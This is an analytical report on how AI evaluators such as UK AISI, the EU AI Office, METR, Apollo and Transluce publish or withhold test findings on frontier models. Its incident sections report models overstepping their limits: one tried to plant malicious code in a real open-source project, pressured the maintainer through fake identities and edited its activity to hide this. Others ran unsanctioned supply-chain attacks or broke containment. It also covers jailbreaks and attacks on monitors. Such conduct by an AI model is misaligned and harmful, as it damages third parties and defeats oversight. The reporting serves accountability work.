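The AI Security Institute published its first technical results in May 2024, covering models already on public sale. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) stated that even basic jailbreaks could defeat these models' safeguards, but it did not name the models. The usual reasons for secrecy are weak once a product has launched. Leaving out the names may have kept relations with developers friendly while the institute was still negotiating for early access. It also meant that businesses could not use the results to choose between chatbots.

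The UK institute followed with named reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, both written with the American institute. For more than eleven months after that, no title or summary in its list of posts named a partner's new model. The institute resumed naming models in November 2025 with a post on whether several of Anthropic's Claude models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. Named reports became fairly regular in 2026.

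The institute's findings have come out after the developer's announcement, four weeks later for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 days later for o1, and six days later for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, so that delay did little harm to ordinary customers.

Some of these results would hardly embarrass a developer. In spring 2026 the institute reported that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. That would worry a security official, but a developer could still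 use it to market the models. Findings about weak safeguards or bad behaviour are a better test of the institute's independence because they have no marketing value.

The American models named in the list's titles and summaries all come from Anthropic or OpenAI, although the institute also has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Perhaps it tested their models and found little worth a separate post, or perhaps it agreed not to publish. If a law required the institute to list every test it completed, even without publishing the results, outsiders could at least see which reports were missing.

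### Findings in developers' own documents

Some of the institute's findings reach the public through system cards, the documents in which developers describe new models and their testing. These findings include the vulnerabilities that Transformer found credited to the institute. The developer decides what the card includes and how to word it. It may agree the wording with the evaluator first, but readers can't tell whether it did.

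A developer can also edit the card later, including any government finding that appears only there. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that the company rewrote parts of the section on alignment (whether the model does what people intend) six days after publication. The revision made the card more cautious by adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and OpenAI deserves credit for logging it.

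Customers can read system cards on launch day, and the cards are a natural place to report a weakness that the developer has just fixed. Suppose the institute finds four ways past a model's safeguards and the developer fixes three. The card could truthfully say that government testers "identified vulnerabilities, which we used to strengthen our safeguards", without disclosing that the fourth still worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. It is hard to tell from the published documents how many of them have been made public or how many remain unfixed.

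### The pooled figures of the Trends Report

In December 2025 the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of testing. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* gives some of its main findings. Models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time the institute's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts this improvement at roughly 40-fold.

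For a government planning its cyber defences, figures like these may be more useful than a report on one model, because they show how fast the whole field is moving. They also let the institute use results that it could not publish separately without exposing a developer's secrets. But pooling hides differences between products. An average success rate of 50% could mean that every model scored 50%, or that one scored 80% and another 20%. According to the report, protection varies across companies, but the pooled figures don't show customers which companies protect their users best.

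### The incident of July 2026

The AI Security Institute faced a harder test of its willingness to publish when one of its own experiments went wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models attacked simulated networks over 122 runs. The testers had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

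The report lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

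Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models, which the institute's public summary doesn't name, had no incidents in the remaining 44 runs. These numbers are small, and most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent, so they don't give reliable rates. Still, a report meant to spare Anthropic would have left these figures out.

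The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute published on 4 August after telling GitHub, the code-hosting site where much of the activity took place.

The same day, Anthropic said the incident showed "the need for a broader conversation" about testing capable agents safely, and it was investigating too. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who called independent testing essential and stressed that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use. The remark about conditions concerned a similar case at Irregular, a private testing company, and the remark about independent testing may have too, so OpenAI's view of the government's findings is less clear. Axios reports no objection from either company.

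This is good evidence that UK AISI will name partners in an unflattering report, but the circumstances made silence difficult. GitHub already knew, and the institute was helping it to notify users whom the agents had contacted. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks. The institute also had to account for its own mistakes. It admitted that some of its instructions had wrongly led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and that it had no live monitoring designed to catch such behaviour. The software developer Willison (2026) described the incident as one in which a government institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". If the institute had hidden all this and the news had leaked, the institute itself would have been at the centre of the scandal.

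The report on GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence, because nobody outside had been harmed and nothing forced the institute to publish. UK AISI tested the model before release, in scenarios simulated entirely by another language model, and again with the filters off. It published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Constantin (2026), the model carried out such attacks in 29.2% of the simulations. The institute reported a higher rate of unsanctioned activity than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

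The institute's report appeared 25 days after OpenAI published its system card. The institute may have spent the extra time on quality checks, discussion with OpenAI, or both. Whatever the reason, the delay would have suited a developer that wanted to keep a critical government report out of the news during launch week.

### What the Freedom of Information Act would release

If the institute decided not to publish a result, such as the score of a model already on sale, a journalist could request it under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act gives anyone the right to request information that a public authority holds, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply.

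The developer might first argue that the score is confidential. Section 41 of the Act protects information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. A score that government staff produced themselves doesn't fit that description well, and the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid data fell outside the American exemption for much the same reason. Even the access agreement might have to be released on request. In 2006 a tribunal ruled that Derry City Council's contract with the airline Ryanair was not information obtained from Ryanair, because the two sides had negotiated it.

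Commercial interests are a bigger obstacle. Section 43 covers information whose release would be likely to harm any person's commercial interests, and unlike the American exemption, it applies even if the information didn't come from the company. A score that would reduce the developer's sales could qualify. But the authority may withhold the score only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the score revealed a dangerous weakness in a widely used product, the journalist would have a strong argument for disclosure.

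Section 36 covers information whose release would, in a minister's reasonable opinion, be likely to harm the effective conduct of public affairs. Because companies give the institute access voluntarily, a minister could argue that they will stop lending their models if the public can obtain the results, as the Veterans Administration argued about hearing aids. The minister could add that Parliament has given the institute no power to demand a model. This exemption is also subject to the public interest test.

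Security exemptions would allow much more to be withheld. The Act gives absolute protection to information supplied by or relating to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre that UK AISI works with on cyber defence. Other material is exempt if withholding it is necessary to safeguard national security, again subject to the public interest test. For some exempt information, the authority may refuse to say whether it holds any, so the journalist might not learn that a test took place.

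Someone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and appeal to a tribunal. But where the public interest test applies, a cabinet minister can override an order to disclose. Ministers have rarely done this, and in 2015 a Supreme Court ruling on Prince Charles's letters to ministers made it much harder for them to override a court or tribunal.

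The Act also gives rights only to the person requesting information, who has to know or guess that a result exists. An official at UK AISI who thinks the public should see a result can't use the Act to publish it against a minister's decision.

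## The EU AI Office, which can compel testing but must keep business secrets

The UK institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a model for testing since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer therefore can't respond to a harsh report by withdrawing from testing. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish what its tests find, so the public may learn no more from compelled testing than from voluntary testing.

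### From an expert's alert to a recall

The strictest rules apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Suppose the model that completed 7 of 10 network intrusion tasks is in this group and is on sale in Europe, but the Commission doesn't yet know what it can do.

The first warning about a model might come from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts the Commission appointed in June 2026. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons. It doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and nobody has to publish it.

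Under Article 91, the Commission can request the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

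Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, the European Commission can demand source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also set a deadline and make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. Evaluators who depend on a developer's consent often get much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

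If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer may instead offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. In the example, the developer promises a better filter, the case ends, and the score may never be published.

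Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself a ground for a fine. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

It is less clear whether the Commission can compel a test before launch. The Act excludes research, testing and development on models that have not yet reached the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model is exempt. However, the July regulation allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, so the Commission evidently expects to intervene before some launches. After AI agents hacked outside organisations in 2026, it was also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

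### The powers used by December 2026

By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions, but did not name them. The Commission asked how they protected models from theft and how much access they gave outside evaluators.

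In the autumn the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about every time their models had breached containment. The scientific panel contributed some of these questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

A Commission spokesman had raised the possibility of recalls in September, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine. An evaluation could still have been under way, because the Commission doesn't have to announce one. In November, an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, eventually, fines.

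The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. This may be partly because the Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even with the power to fine developers, a small team that needs them to explain their systems depends to some extent on their goodwill.

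### What the Commission must keep secret

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information "obtained in carrying out their tasks". This wording arguably covers a score that the AI Office's staff produced themselves because, unlike the American exemption, it isn't limited to information obtained "from a person".

Officials must protect certain interests when handling information, including trade secrets, confidential business information, investigations and public security. This doesn't make every test score secret. A score of "7 of 10" reveals no source code and little about how the developer built the model, though the developer would probably still call it confidential business information. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can undermine other transparency duties in the Act by claiming too much information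 as proprietary.

Article 78 also preserves the Commission's existing rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". If the Commission were about to recall the model, it could rely on this provision to tell customers why. The provision is less useful for a routine test result, because it creates no new right to warn and the Act doesn't define a warning.

Another paragraph of Article 78 requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it. This reduces the damage a leak could do, but the logs needed to check a published score could be gone by the time an outsider questions it.

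Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the general duty of professional secrecy that underlies Article 78. It forbids EU officials, even after they leave their jobs, to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly about companies. The July regulation applies the same duty to outside experts appointed by the Commission, so an expert who found the 7-of-10 result could not freely publish it if the Commission did not.

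The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, explained what this duty covers in a 2006 case about an Austrian banking cartel. Information is protected if only a limited number of people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake objectively deserves protection. The unpublished score easily meets the first condition and may meet the second if publishing it would drive customers away. The developer's case is weakest on the third, because the court held that a company's wish to hide the details of its own illegal conduct deserves no special protection. But a bad test result isn't necessarily evidence of a breach, so the ruling helps the Commission most when the developer has also broken the Act.

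### Permission to publish without a duty

In the same ruling, the court held that EU institutions may generally publish the acts they adopt unless EU law forbids it, even if no rule requires publication. The case concerned a formal decision, and a court might treat a technical test report differently. Still, the Commission is probably allowed to publish any part of an evaluation that contains no protected information.

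The AI Office has no duty to publish its findings. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but not the results of testing them. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. The omission in the AI Act may well be deliberate. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a design in which sensitive information is shared confidentially with narrower audiences.

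The July regulation lets the Commission disclose information even if the developer objects. If the Commission decides that supposedly confidential information isn't secret, or that an overriding interest justifies disclosing it, it tells the company, which has a week to object. The Commission can then adopt a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date at least a week later, so the whole procedure could take little more than two weeks. But these rules belong to a chapter on proceedings that may end in a fine, and they deal largely with showing the case file to the accused company. They may not apply to an evaluation that the AI Office carries out before any proceedings begin.

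The Commission might also have its own reasons not to publish findings. The AI Office is not independent of the commissioners, who both regulate American companies and negotiate with the United States. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement in November 2026 but had so far failed to win over President Trump. If a damaging report on an American model came at an awkward moment in such talks, no rule would stop the Commission from postponing it.

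### What a developer could contest

The Court of Justice can review all Commission decisions under the Act, as Recital 169 confirms. A developer could therefore challenge a formal decision demanding access, ordering disclosure or imposing a fine, and the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to comment in writing, in up to 50 pages. The developer probably couldn't challenge a test report in isolation, because EU courts normally review only acts that change someone's legal position.

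A judge can suspend publication during a lawsuit, but filing the lawsuit doesn't automatically stop it. In 2013 the president of the General Court blocked the Commission from publishing some details of a car-glass cartel that the manufacturer Pilkington regarded as business secrets. The court rejected Pilkington's case in 2015. An AI model could be obsolete after a delay that long, as it could after an American records lawsuit.

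A developer could also object that a report accuses it of breaking the law without giving it a way to defend itself. In 2007 the General Court ruled for Pergan, a chemicals company that the Commission had described as a cartel member in a published decision. The decision was not addressed to Pergan, so the company could not have challenged the finding in court. The AI Office would be safer publishing that a model completed 7 of 10 tasks than publishing, without a formal decision, that the developer had failed its legal duty to reduce risk.

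### What an outsider could request

Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents request Commission documents. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply, and another 15 if the requester asks it to reconsider a refusal. After a second refusal, the requester can challenge it in the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who can't force disclosure.

The Commission must refuse disclosure if it would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. That exception does not apply if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. The Commission could therefore withhold the evaluation of an American model on diplomatic grounds, no matter how useful it would be to European customers.

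The courts let the Commission presume that disclosing cartel and merger files would do harm, without examining each document. The Commission would probably claim the same for AI Act investigations. A requester could cite a 2020 ruling in which the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's release of a clinical study report over the objections of the drug's maker, PTC Therapeutics, because the company had not shown concretely how disclosure would harm it. An evaluation of a model already on sale resembles a drug study at least as much as it resembles a cartel file, but the resemblance to a cartel file is stronger if the evaluation is part of an open investigation. An investigation can also stay open for years, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and its own investigative steps restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

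### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the relevant developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that they can use to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and found nobody suitable.

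The Code calls for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, doesn't specify what that means in practice. They propose three levels of access, from asking the model questions with little background information to examining its internal workings. The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, lists expertise and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence as criteria. That summary doesn't mention a right to publish, which depends mainly on the evaluator's contract with the developer.

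Signatories send the AI Office a full safety report on each model and publish a summary if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material from the summary that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The developer decides what to remove, so the summary could leave out the 7 of 10. The AI Office would have the full report and could complain that the summary left out too much, but the Code doesn't require the developer to get the Office's approval before publishing.

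The Code's strongest protection for publication covers independent evaluators who study models after release. Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, including the developer's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. That policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. Neither the Code nor the Act sets a deadline for publishing findings by the Commission's own testers.

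## Written terms between AI companies and private evaluators

A private evaluator can't fine a developer or demand a model, so what it may publish depends on its contract. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and several of their evaluators publicly described parts of those contracts. NIST has not done the same for CAISI's agreements. The accounts show what developers will let outsiders publish, even after working inside the company, and a government evaluator could reasonably ask for terms at least as good.

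The contracts cover "embedded" assessments, in which the evaluator's staff usually work in the developer's offices and study its internal models, records and practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out the first one in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). An evaluator with that much access will inevitably learn trade secrets, and most of the bargaining over publication concerns those secrets.

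### Anthropic's terms for METR and for newer evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But in private negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. This account comes from two unnamed people.

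The public terms followed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and stated that "METR will publish the results of its risk assessments". Anthropic can't veto the reports of the six METR staff, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reported. But it can require narrow redactions, because, it explained, some safety information could help malicious actors or is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the power as covering "certain sensitive findings". A power to redact findings would be more serious than a power to redact evidence, because readers can still make some use of a conclusion published without its evidence.

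Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. New firms are subject to a consent clause, which lets Anthropic review their reports and withhold approval until the firms are familiar with its models. It is reasonable to worry that a newcomer could badly misread an internal system, but a comment period would be enough to correct the mistake. The exception, as Stan describes it, also has no fixed end.

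### OpenAI's terms for four outside teams

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, which can give it time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. In its September principles for assessors, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

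Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. The team will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Apollo that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

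The ban on cutting a finding merely because it is unfavourable addresses softening directly, but it would be hard to apply unless the company stated its real motive. Nearly everything an embedded team learns is confidential, so a company that dislikes a finding can almost always give a permitted reason for cutting the evidence.

Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company a partial veto over publication of what its staff reveal.

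Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to start a six-week assessment pilot with OpenAI in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab has "editorial control" of its report. OpenAI receives the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce may disclose whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see whether OpenAI narrowed the scope of the tests.

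But the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one of them. This is a large exception for an embedded assessment, because the risks of a company's internal use of AI are among the main reasons for placing evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of its foundation's board, will get the complete findings.

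Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, has a different role. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the whole programme falls far short of what the company promised. Transluce agrees that the access falls short, saying it is not comparable to an employee's.

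### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR had started work at Anthropic on 12 August, two months before the company announced its terms. On 5 November, METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

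The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. A ratio of 2 means the company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| METR's estimate | Result | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
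| Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, relative to earlier growth | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | A rough version, using public benchmark scores for released models |
| The same ratio under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | How much the answer depends on the method |
| The ratio when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times | A rough version, again from public scores |
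| Anthropic's overall rate of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | Whether the estimate fits the published figures |
| Share of the speed-up that AI caused | Perhaps 80% | Very little, because it depends on judgements about the company's internal work |

At the top of the assessment, METR stated that Anthropic had "rights to redact any non-public information in this post". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some of the missing items were hard to describe without revealing them.

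A right to remove "any non-public information" covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, so Anthropic had to choose how narrowly to use it. METR's main protection was its right to tell readers that the company had made cuts and that they mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had carried a much more reassuring notice that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Readers had reason to take the November warning seriously because METR doesn't issue the same one every time.

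They could also question the headline estimate using what METR did publish. Including other developers' models lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Someone who finds the first explanation more convincing will suspect that the true acceleration is below 2.

Readers can't do the same with the missing evidence. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. This makes the loss worse, because outside readers are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Outsiders also can't repeat METR's eleven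 weeks at Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluator's expertise matter as well as access.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic broadly agreed with the finding that AI was speeding up its research. Amodei had been citing fast progress as a reason for the industry to slow down, and investors might even welcome it. Because the finding was not especially unwelcome to the company, the assessment shows more about how Anthropic treats sensitive evidence than about how it treats bad news.

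METR published harsher conclusions the same day in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

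METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was true but misleading. METR was able to publish this criticism, which drew on private figures, even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the analysis of a staff survey, in which Anthropic had miscounted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

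The way METR handled Anthropic's response to that review would also suit a government evaluator. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, so METR wrote an updated review covering the changes. METR published both reviews in May, recommended that readers use the original and described the differences in an appendix. If it had published only the updated review, readers might never have learned how weak the first version of Anthropic's report was.

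In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, so neither tested how Anthropic would respond if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep using.

### The MPs' request for the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted acceleration report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

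Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason concerns competitors, so it doesn't directly apply to a committee of MPs, though the company might worry about a leak. Byrne's letter made a request and did not invoke the formal power of Commons committees to call for papers, which they have little practical means of enforcing, particularly against a foreign company.

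The correspondence shows that Anthropic itself decides whether its reason for each cut is good enough. METR has seen the evidence and is probably the outsider best placed to judge whether the cuts are justified. It could tell readers that the cuts were important, but it could not restore what Anthropic had removed.

Transluce can raise disputes over redactions first with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It may also approach the committee directly. The committee can compare the full findings with the public report, which no outsider can do for METR's assessment of Anthropic. But the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a neutral judge of what OpenAI may keep secret.

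### Recommended terms and evaluators' own standards

Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Each report should give the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer should see the report before publication and have "a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information". The evaluator should keep editorial control and state whether any redactions are material to its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for private auditors similarly distinguishes corrections from conclusions.

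Discussing a draft with the company can improve a report. In July and August 2026, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's internal models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI agreed to two extra visits so that the evaluators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of the report. The investigation was planned for two days and took six.

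The paper also considers how much to disclose and to whom, with options for the public ranging from no information about the review to a detailed report. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the developer's board or another oversight body, and then to a government body if they failed to address them. This arrangement could suit the missing METR evidence, with the public getting the conclusions while a government evaluator checks the full evidence. But the government evaluator would then need its own right to announce that the evidence did not support the conclusions.

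Evaluators have also begun to write common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association in the field, publishes AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot, which should help readers compare that pilot with other assessments. METR bases its redaction notices on its own published approach to transparency. These standards bind a developer only if it agrees to them in a contract. A developer that objects can choose a different evaluator unless a law restricts the choice, as some bills before Congress would do by licensing auditors.

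### Renewal and enforcement

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't finalised the details. Six weeks from early December is mid-January, so OpenAI may be deciding how much access to offer next while it reads the first report. OpenAI also approves the individual staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but it could lose the access it wants from OpenAI.

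Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting evaluators' independence by rotating them between reviews and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed. These measures reduce the influence of friendships and job offers, but they don't stop the developer from declining another review. The paper also notes that if reviews are one-off, developers may prefer to commission them when they expect good results.

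If a company broke its promise and blocked a report, the evaluator could sue for breach of contract, though it would need the same company's cooperation for its next assessment. A customer or journalist usually couldn't sue, because courts let outsiders enforce a contract only in limited circumstances, such as when the parties meant to give them that right. A consumer regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but only if it learned of the breach. If the evaluator instead published evidence after the company had validly redacted it, the company could sue for breach of contract and perhaps for misuse of trade secrets.

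If a company blocks a report, the evaluator's quickest remedy would be to say so publicly, provided its confidentiality terms allow this. The evaluator could also negotiate a clause that lets it publish finished work after the contract ends. That would protect a report already under way, but the company could still refuse to sign another contract.

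## The Federal Reserve's duty to publish bank stress test results

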